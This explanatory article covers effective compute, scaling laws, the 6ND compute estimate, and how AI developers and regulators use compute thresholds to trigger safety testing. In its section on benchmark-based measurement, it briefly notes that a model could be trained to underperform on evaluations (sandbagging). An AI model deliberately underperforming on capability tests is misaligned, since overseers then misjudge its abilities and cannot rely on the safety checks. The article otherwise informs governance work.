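# Effective compute: how a 2.5-fold larger model can mean six times the training scale

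## Training compute, scaling laws and the idea of effective compute

Effective compute measures how good a trained AI model is by the number of arithmetic operations a fixed reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. It combines the size of the model, the amount of training data, the raw computation, and the quality of the training methods into one number. AI companies have used it to decide when a model has improved enough since its last safety tests to need new ones.

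Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. In that version, Google aimed to test its models for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute grew sixfold (6x). A footnote gave a rough estimate that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to only a 2 to 2.5x increase in model size, though a newcomer would probably expect the model to be six times as large. Google has revised the document several times since, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on April 17, 2026.

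### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of web documents containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens that a developer runs through the model in training, with repeated text counted each time it is used.

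Loss is the model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of around 14 per cent. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because nobody can always predict which word a writer will choose next. The part of the loss that scaling cannot remove is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

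### Counting the operations

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, in which the model trains at length on general text, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning.

FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a common chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, carries out 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

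Researchers can estimate C from just the number of parameters and the number of tokens, without monitoring the chips, because training takes nearly the same amount of computation for every token.

That work has two stages. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum. This makes 2 operations per parameter, or about 2N per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the loss. For every layer of the model it needs two results: how the loss depends on that layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. Each result costs about as much as the forward pass did, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The two passes together take 6N, and over D tokens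 the total is:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula is an approximation, and the main thing it omits is part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in its context. (The transformer is the architecture that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and the standard one for language models.) The omitted part grows with the length of the context, not with N. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it is small when the context is much shorter than 12 times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For a model with a width of 8,192 and standard proportions, the omitted computation would equal the forward-pass computation in the formula at a context of about 98,000 tokens, but it hardly matters at one or two thousand.

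*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the 6ND shorthand with a fuller count of the operations for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count ranged from 1 per cent below 6ND to 10 per cent above it, so 6ND is accurate enough for comparing training runs whose compute differs several-fold.

The same researchers, at DeepMind, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

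- 6 × 70 billion parameters = 420 billion FLOP per token
- 420 billion × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

About 3,100 A100 chips could do this in a week at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not sustain. (DeepMind used Google's own chips.)

Because C depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, compute grows faster than model size whenever a developer adds data along with parameters. A model with twice the parameters and twice the training tokens takes four times the compute. Added data explains most of the gap between Google's 6x increase in training scale and its 2 to 2.5x increase in model size.

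### Scaling laws

C measures the compute used to train a model, but how well the model performs is an empirical question. Researchers address it with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or compute. They train a range of models, mostly small ones, record the loss of each and fit a curve to the results.

Google's page defining effective compute links to an early study of this kind. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they divided the training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model at every size. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time. On all four tasks, error fell along a power law once the model had enough data to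 do better than guessing. They expected the curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, but did not reach that point on any of the four tasks.

A power law, written in terms of compute, has the form:

reducible loss = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are fitted constants. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−b), whatever the starting value of C. For example, if the first tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the reducible loss, the next tenfold increase removes a tenth of what is left. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line, and b is its steepness.

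Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues extended the approach to model size and compute, using transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens. They found power laws for all three, with exponents of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute when the developer allocates it efficiently. Whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference at a given number of parameters.

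These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data is not the bottleneck. With the exponent of 0.050, six times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.91, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the gain from each doubling of model or dataset size as only a few per cent. The loss falls slowly but regularly, and this regularity makes it possible to convert between loss and compute.

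Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without an irreducible term, although they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues included one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite data. If N and D grow in the proportions that minimise the loss for each compute budget, the last two terms shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss is again a power law in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature away from the fit across their range of budgets, which makes long extrapolations from small models risky.

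### Why raw operations are not enough

A scaling law holds for one training method. With another method, the same number of operations can give a better or worse result. In the best-known example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
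| Training compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla used 17 per cent more compute by the shorthand formula. Under the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, that much extra compute would lower the loss by less than 1 per cent, so it can't account for much of the difference. The main change was the split of the budget between parameters and tokens, though Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text.

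A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of splitting compute differently between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with the same depth-to-width ratio at 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, based on the earlier scaling law, and one with 2.80 billion, based on their own analysis. The smaller model, trained on more text, ended with the lower loss.

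So a FLOP figure that doesn't account for the training method leaves out part of what determines quality. The method's effect can be expressed as an equivalent amount of data or compute. When Hestness and colleagues switched optimisers on a character-level language model, the loss fell by about 5 per cent at every size of training set, while the slope of the curve hardly changed. With a slope of about 0.094, a developer who kept the old optimiser would have needed roughly 1.7 times as much data to get the same improvement. The same reasoning works for compute.

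### Effective compute as the correction

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues count one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. By this measure, they calculated that Chinchilla's new split of compute between model size and training data was equivalent to 2 to 4 times as much compute for the largest models of the time. They credit the idea to earlier work on image recognition, including a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown.

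Effective compute multiplies this kind of factor by the physical compute, meaning the operations that the chips really carried out. Suppose that an older model took 10²³ FLOP, and that its successor takes three times as many with methods twice as efficient:

- Physical compute: 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3x the older model
- Effective compute: 3 × 2 = 6x the older model, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP with the old methods

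The last figure, 6 × 10²³ operations, is hypothetical. It is the compute the developer would have needed without the better methods. Heim and Koessler therefore call effective compute a relative metric. A figure such as "4x" means little without a reference model and a measure of performance, for instance 4x relative to GPT-4 on test loss.

A developer can increase effective compute sixfold in many ways, such as using six times as many operations with unchanged methods, or the same number of operations with methods six times as efficient. For safety testing, this is the measure's main advantage over a plain count of FLOP, because a company that tracked only its physical compute could train a much more capable model with the same amount of compute as before and never trigger a new round of tests.

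The multiplication assumes that a method that is twice as efficient at one scale is twice as efficient at every scale, so the lines for the old and new methods run parallel on a graph with logarithmic axes. Hestness and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the curve without making it steeper, but their language models predate the general use of transformers. A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), concludes that some innovations save more compute at larger scales, in which case the factor depends on the scale and on the reference model. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI from the research group Epoch AI, uses effective compute as its central input and lists the same simplification among its limitations. A single multiplier is best read as an approximation that holds near the scale at which it was measured.

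Scale comparisons use ratios rather than differences because of the power law. Adding 5 × 10²³ FLOP to a run of 10²³ makes it six times as large and, with an exponent of 0.050, cuts the reducible loss by about 9 per cent. Adding the same amount to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cuts it by about 0.02 per cent. If tests were required after a fixed number of extra operations, a small model could therefore improve a lot before its next test, while a large model would need many tests despite barely changing.

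Ratios also depend less on the choice of reference method. If a different reference method needed twice as many operations for every model, all the effective compute figures would double, but the ratio between any two would stay the same. Successive increases multiply, so two 6x increases make a 36x increase.

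## How effective compute is calculated and who can check it

In a footnote to its 2024 framework, Google defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one metric. Model size and dataset size already determine compute through the 6ND formula, so algorithmic progress is the only item that a plain FLOP count leaves out. Google didn't specify the measure of performance or the reference method in the footnote, so nobody outside the company could calculate effective compute from it.

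Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a more exact definition of growth in effective compute between two models. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K if the pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangerous capabilities it tests for. It also used effective compute to limit training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable capability, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. A developer can only respect such a limit if it can measure effective compute before the run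 ends.

Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. Its policy gives no formula, dataset weights or baseline curve. But both companies' definitions fit the same basic calculation, which uses a scaling law in reverse.

### From a loss back to a quantity of compute

A scaling law normally predicts loss from compute. To find effective compute, a developer measures a model's loss and uses the scaling law to estimate how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach it.

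1. The developer fixes a reference method, meaning an architecture, an optimiser, a mix of training text and a rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. It trains models at several scales with this method. If each model takes ten times the compute of the one below it, all the smaller ones together cost only about a ninth as much as the largest.
2. It measures the loss of each reference model on the same held-out text and fits the curve L(C) = E + B·C^(−γ). E is the irreducible loss, and B and γ are constants that set the height and steepness of the rest.
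3. It measures the new model's loss on that same text.
4. It solves the equation for the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's loss.
5. It divides the result by the baseline model's compute.

The fourth step takes a little algebra. Subtracting E from both sides leaves the reducible loss, L − E = B·C^(−γ). Solving for C gives:

effective compute = (B / (L − E))^(1/γ)

The baseline model lies on the curve, so the same equation gives its compute from its own loss. When the developer divides one by the other, B cancels:

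K = (reducible loss before / reducible loss after)^(1/γ)

So the increase depends only on the two reducible losses and the exponent γ. Because γ is small, 1/γ is a large power, and a modest fall in loss corresponds to a large multiple of compute.

This example uses an irreducible loss of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, which are illustrative and don't come from any company's real baseline. The baseline model has a loss of 1.94, and the new model 1.88.

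- Reducible loss before: 1.94 − 1.69 = 0.25
- Reducible loss after: 1.88 − 1.69 = 0.19
- Ratio: 0.25 / 0.19 ≈ 1.316
- K = 1.316^(1/0.15) = 1.316^6.67 ≈ 6.2

The total loss fell by only 3 per cent, but the reducible loss fell by 24 per cent. The reference method would have needed about 6.2 times the compute to match that reduction. If the baseline run took 10²⁴ FLOP, the new model's effective compute is 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips carried out 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the remaining factor of about 2.1 came from better methods or data.

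### How far the answer moves

Small changes to the inputs change K a lot.

| Inputs | K |
|---|---|
| Original illustration | 6.2 |
| New loss of 1.885 instead of 1.88 | 5.2 |
| E of 1.60, exponent still 0.15 | 3.6 |
| E of 1.60, exponent refitted to 0.110 | 5.8 |
| Exponent of 0.14, E still 1.69 | 7.1 |
| Exponent of 0.16, E still 1.69 | 5.6 |

An error of 0.005 in the new model's loss, about a quarter of one per cent, lowers the result by a whole unit. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the same error is a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. With the illustration's exponent, an error of 0.001 shifts K by about 3.5 per cent when the reducible loss is 0.19, and by about 13 per cent when it is 0.05.

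The drop to 3.6 overstates how sensitive the result is to E, the irreducible loss. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it together with the exponent from the same reference models, and a lower E makes the rest of the curve flatter. To account for this, the fourth row of the table uses the exponent that keeps the curve's slope at the baseline unchanged, which removes most of the difference.

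The original and refitted constants give different results for models far from the baseline. If a much better model reached a loss of 1.78, the increase in effective compute would be about 910x under the original constants and about 320x under the refitted ones, an almost threefold difference. The two curves pass through the same baseline point at the same slope, so it is hard to tell them apart using losses measured near that point.

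This matters in practice because the new model will usually be better than every reference model, since a developer has little reason to spend its largest budget on a method it has already improved on. The developer therefore reads K from a part of the curve where it has no measurements. It can extrapolate less far by using each new flagship as the next baseline and fitting a new curve, but then the errors multiply along with the increases. Three successive readings that are each 20 per cent too high overstate the total by 73 per cent.

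The result also depends on the reference method. A constant difference in efficiency between methods cancels in the ratio, but a difference in how steeply loss falls with compute doesn't. The last two rows of the table show that even a small difference in steepness changes the result. For the same reason, a developer can't use constants from the literature. Under the compute curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.88 would count as only a 1.9x increase in effective compute.

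The result also depends on the text on which the developer measures the loss. A model can improve more on code than on scientific writing, so the weights in a mix like Anthropic's matter. Suppose a new model shows an increase of 6x on code and 3x on scientific writing. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the overall increase is 4.2x with equal weights, but 3.6x if scientific writing gets three quarters of the weight. Anthropic's trigger for a full round of safety tests was 4x, so the weights alone could determine whether a model crossed it. The developer must also keep the test text out of the training data and adjust for models that divide text into tokens differently, since losses per token aren't directly comparable when the tokens differ in length.

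### Benchmark scores instead of loss

A developer could fit its baseline curve to scores on a benchmark, a standardised test of some ability, instead of to loss. Heim and Koessler describe a range of possible measures, from test loss at the technical end to capability benchmarks. Loss is easier to measure and changes smoothly with compute. Benchmarks are closer to what a model can do in the world, but their scores can jump suddenly as compute grows.

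The calculation is awkward where scores jump or stay flat as training scale increases. If reference models at three scales, each ten times the last, score 97, 98 and 98 per cent, a new model that scores 98 per cent might match either of the two larger ones. Weak models present the same problem because they all score close to what they would get by guessing.

Benchmark scores also depend on how testers run the benchmark. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which prompting techniques to allow, such as showing the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step, or on whether to test before or after fine-tuning. A company could also choose convenient benchmarks, or train a model to underperform on them (known as sandbagging).

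Loss is harder to manipulate, but it is a weaker guide to danger. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the measure it is based on, and that a figure based on loss is about as good as training compute. That seems slightly unfair, because a figure based on loss reflects better methods, which a count of operations cannot. They also worry, more persuasively, that a number that appears to combine compute and capability may give a false impression of completeness. A company or regulator that trusts it might then skip a proper risk assessment.

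### What an outsider can count

Physical compute is much easier to check. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a study of the subject by outside experts, whose views are not the Commission's. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to estimate a training run. One is the 6ND formula. The other starts from the hardware:

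C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. In language-model training it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier steps.

The two methods can be compared using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. An outsider who knew this and knew that the chips had run for 70 days (a hypothetical figure), but did not know their utilisation, would estimate between 2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, and a more detailed count that includes the long texts used in part of the training gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

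For 23 models with enough public data for both methods, the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both, so that a regulator could compare them and ask for an explanation of any large gap. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is a generous margin. This check would catch a company that carelessly misreported one estimate, but not one that falsified both consistently.

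Cloud providers offer a more independent check because they know from billing, without seeing the model, how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues list three obstacles to this: about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, a developer could split its work between several providers, and some AI companies own their data centres or have close ties to the firms that do.

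An outsider checking effective compute would also need the losses of the reference models, the fitted constants, the test text with its weights, and the new model's loss on that text. These are internal research results, and a competitor could use them to work out how far the company's methods had advanced. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute alongside ordinary training compute would also reveal this, because dividing the first by the second gives the gain from better methods.

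When a developer releases the model itself, as Meta did with Llama, researchers can measure its loss on text they choose and compare it with a curve from public models. This gives a usable effective compute figure, but the baseline and test text differ from the developer's. If the two figures disagreed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or whether the difference came from the baseline and test text.

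One check suggested in the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues is similar to effective compute. Regulators would estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores and investigate any model that scores unusually well for the compute its developer declared. Like effective compute, this method uses a scaling law in reverse, working from performance back to compute, but it relies on a public curve instead of a private one. An unusually high score could mean that the developer hid some of its training operations or that it used them more efficiently, and the score alone can't show which.

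### The thresholds in law

Legislators in the European Union and California chose to count raw operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold in May 2026, and 10²³ as the lower threshold for treating a model as general-purpose.

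These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. Including integer operations prevents a developer from leaving part of the training out of the count by doing it in whole-number arithmetic. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, includes a foreseeable, material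 contribution to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage.

By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. Even the rough hardware estimate, whose range spans a factor of three, is enough to show this. Errors of this size are tolerable when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. A company that starts new tests at 4x effective compute has less room for error, because being off by a factor of 1.4 changes a measurement of 4x to 5.6x or 2.9x.

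### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler are the main defenders of this approach. They accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. But they argue that regulators need an easy-to-apply first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that training compute is the best one available.

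A large part of the case for raw compute is that developers can calculate it before training, because they plan expensive runs carefully. A regulator can therefore learn of a model before it exists, and the developer can secure its systems against theft before training begins. Measuring effective compute requires a model that is at least partly trained. Developers can forecast it, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts still highly unreliable.

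Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least with a given set of methods, and using more of it costs more. At an optimistic rental price for chips, training runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are estimated to cost about $7 million and $70 million. Most universities and small companies would therefore fall below a high threshold.

Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with filters in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their systemic risks, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant before it starts a full ecological assessment. These initial measurements don't determine what must ultimately be done. Heim and Koessler want compute to determine which AI models a developer must evaluate, and the evaluations to determine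 which safeguards the developer needs.

They think effective compute suits a company's internal decisions, where staff have the data and can choose when to test a model. They recommended against using it for regulation because there is no standard method and outside bodies have limited access and expertise. They hope for something better eventually, and suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks could make effective compute a sort of "GDP per capita" for AI performance.

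A threshold based on raw operations can miss the better of two models. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as an older reference. Its effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵. A second company uses the older methods and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the second model crosses the European threshold, although the first is better. As methods improve, more models like the first will appear.

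Lowering the threshold over time would keep it at the same level of capability, but Heim and Koessler point out that it would also cover more and more developers with modest resources. They also see reasons to raise it, since regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at handling them. Regulators therefore couldn't set the threshold from a measure of algorithmic progress alone, even an accurate one.

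### The case against

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute thresholds are likely to fail. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work, and that no legislator had explained why the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only about 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. She credits better data, fine-tuning and other techniques that add little or no training compute.

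This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, while the laws count operations. A small model can use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher and would fit Hooker's list, but it used slightly more compute. Her broader point still holds, since better data and methods do lower the compute needed for a given performance, but parameter counts don't measure by how much.

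Her objections to FLOP as a legal measure are stronger. Two models with the same training compute fall into the same category even if only one of them has had safety training. A company may combine several models, each below the threshold, in one product, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to add up their training compute. She also points to gains from extra computation while a model is in use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

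Hooker's example is the US executive order of 2023, since revoked. Besides its general threshold of 10²⁶, it had a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, but in her view it did not present a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Two models already had biological abilities without being trained mainly on such data.

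She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically because it is set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Erben and colleagues answered her a year later. Heim is one of the four authors, so this is partly a defence of his own position. They agree that smaller models will reach abilities that once took more compute, but note that the AI Act also lets the authorities classify a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. To use that power, however, the regulator would first have to notice the model, which the threshold was meant to help it do.

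The two sides disagree less about a moving threshold than their tone suggests. Erben and colleagues also consider one that follows the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run, and they recommend a review twice a year. When Hooker wrote in July 2024, only a handful of models were above 10²⁵ and, by her account, no model in use had reached 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues worried instead that too many models would pass the threshold. Aggressive projections suggested that hundreds might pass 10²⁵ by 2026, far more than a regulator could examine properly, so Erben and colleagues advised raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

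### Which operations count

Even a count of operations needs rules about what to include, and experts and laws differ on them. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the compute, and many other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Erben and colleagues favour a wider count too, and note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's training compute after pretraining.

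Erben and colleagues count any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, with exceptions for work whose results would be useful elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the count has to include more than the 6ND formula covers. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the work. The searches depended on the system's state at that moment and would have been of little use for training another model, so Erben and colleagues include them.

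Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate text that one model writes for training another, because a developer can store and reuse that text, much like text written by people. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the AI Act's own explanatory recital, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They also describe how hard it would be to count this compute, since a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred, keep only one, and end up with the same training example after using very different amounts of compute.

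The California Legislature seems to have known that counting operations would not be enough for long. It accepts in the findings accompanying *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

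## Why 2.5 times the parameters means about 6 times the compute

Google DeepMind (2024) estimated in footnote 3 of its May 17, 2024, framework that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to approximately a 2 to 2.5x increase in model size. It gave no derivation and warned that there is "no direct relationship" between the two. But published scaling laws lead to almost the same range, which suggests how Google probably arrived at the estimate.

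### The square rule

Training compute is about 6ND. Suppose that a developer always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. D is then 20N, and the formula becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

So compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model with 2.5 times the parameters takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the compute. Conversely, six times the compute is enough to train a model with √6 ≈ 2.45 times the parameters. The factor of 120 cancels when one model's compute is divided by another's, so any other fixed ratio of tokens to parameters gives the same answer.

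Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 400 million parameters needs 8.0 billion tokens and 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and that one with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger model has 2.5 times the parameters and needs 2.5 times the tokens and 6.3 times the compute.

The square rule makes two assumptions. The first is that methods stay the same, so that effective compute grows by the same factor as physical compute. The second is that tokens grow exactly as fast as parameters, which is true only if the best model size grows as the square root of compute. A more general version allows any power a:

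N ∝ C^a

If parameters grow by a factor m, compute then grows by:

K = m^(1/a)

When a = 0.5, this is the square rule. If a is higher, the developer should use more of each increase in compute for parameters and less for data, so a 2.5x increase in parameters comes with a smaller increase in compute.

### Why parameters and data grow together

The value of a follows from the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where the second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, N, and the third is the penalty for finite data, D. A fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model has to train on less text.

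At the split with the lowest loss, a small shift in either direction makes no difference. If the developer adds 1 per cent more parameters, the first penalty falls by about α per cent of its value. The developer must also give up about 1 per cent of the tokens, and the second penalty rises by about β per cent of its value. At the optimum these two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Now suppose that the budget grows and the developer multiplies the parameters by m. The left side shrinks by a factor of m^α. For the right side to shrink equally, the tokens must grow by a factor of m^(α/β). Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by:

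m × m^(α/β) = m^((α+β)/β)

Comparing this with K = m^(1/a) gives a = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and tokens grow as fast as parameters. If β is larger than α, each additional token helps more in the long run, so the developer needs fewer new tokens for each new parameter, and a is above one half.

### What the published exponents imply

Kaplan and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways, using more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated the third estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got a different answer.

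| Estimate | Exponent a | Growth in tokens for 2.5x parameters | Growth in compute for 2.5x parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best model size at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 2.6x | 6.5x |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 2.9x | 7.3x |
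| Besiroglu and colleagues, loss formula refitted | 0.513 | 2.4x | 6.0x |

The 7.3x is probably a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. When they fitted the same loss formula to those runs, they got quite different constants. The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20, which its other two methods supported. The refitted constants also give about 20.

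The original error range was also suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, which the Epoch AI team calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. One of the study's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers caused it to stop before it had found the best fit.

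The refit has a standard error of about 0.018, which gives an 80 per cent interval for a of roughly 0.49 to 0.54. For a model with 2.5 times the parameters, that means 5.5 to 6.5 times the compute.

### Why the first estimate was so different

With ten times the compute, a developer using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.50, the developer would increase both about 3.2 times.

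Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The earlier study used one long schedule for every model, so when a model stopped training early, its learning rate had not yet come down and its loss was higher than necessary.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, over 900 runs in all. They started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected it one step at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the exponent changed as follows:

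| Set-up | Exponent a | Growth in compute for 2.5x parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 3.0x |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 3.7x |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 4.6x |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 5.0x |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 6.3x |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left that layer out when they counted computation. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, the layer accounts for about 10 per cent of the computation in the larger models but about 90 per cent in the smallest, so leaving it out distorts the trend across model sizes.

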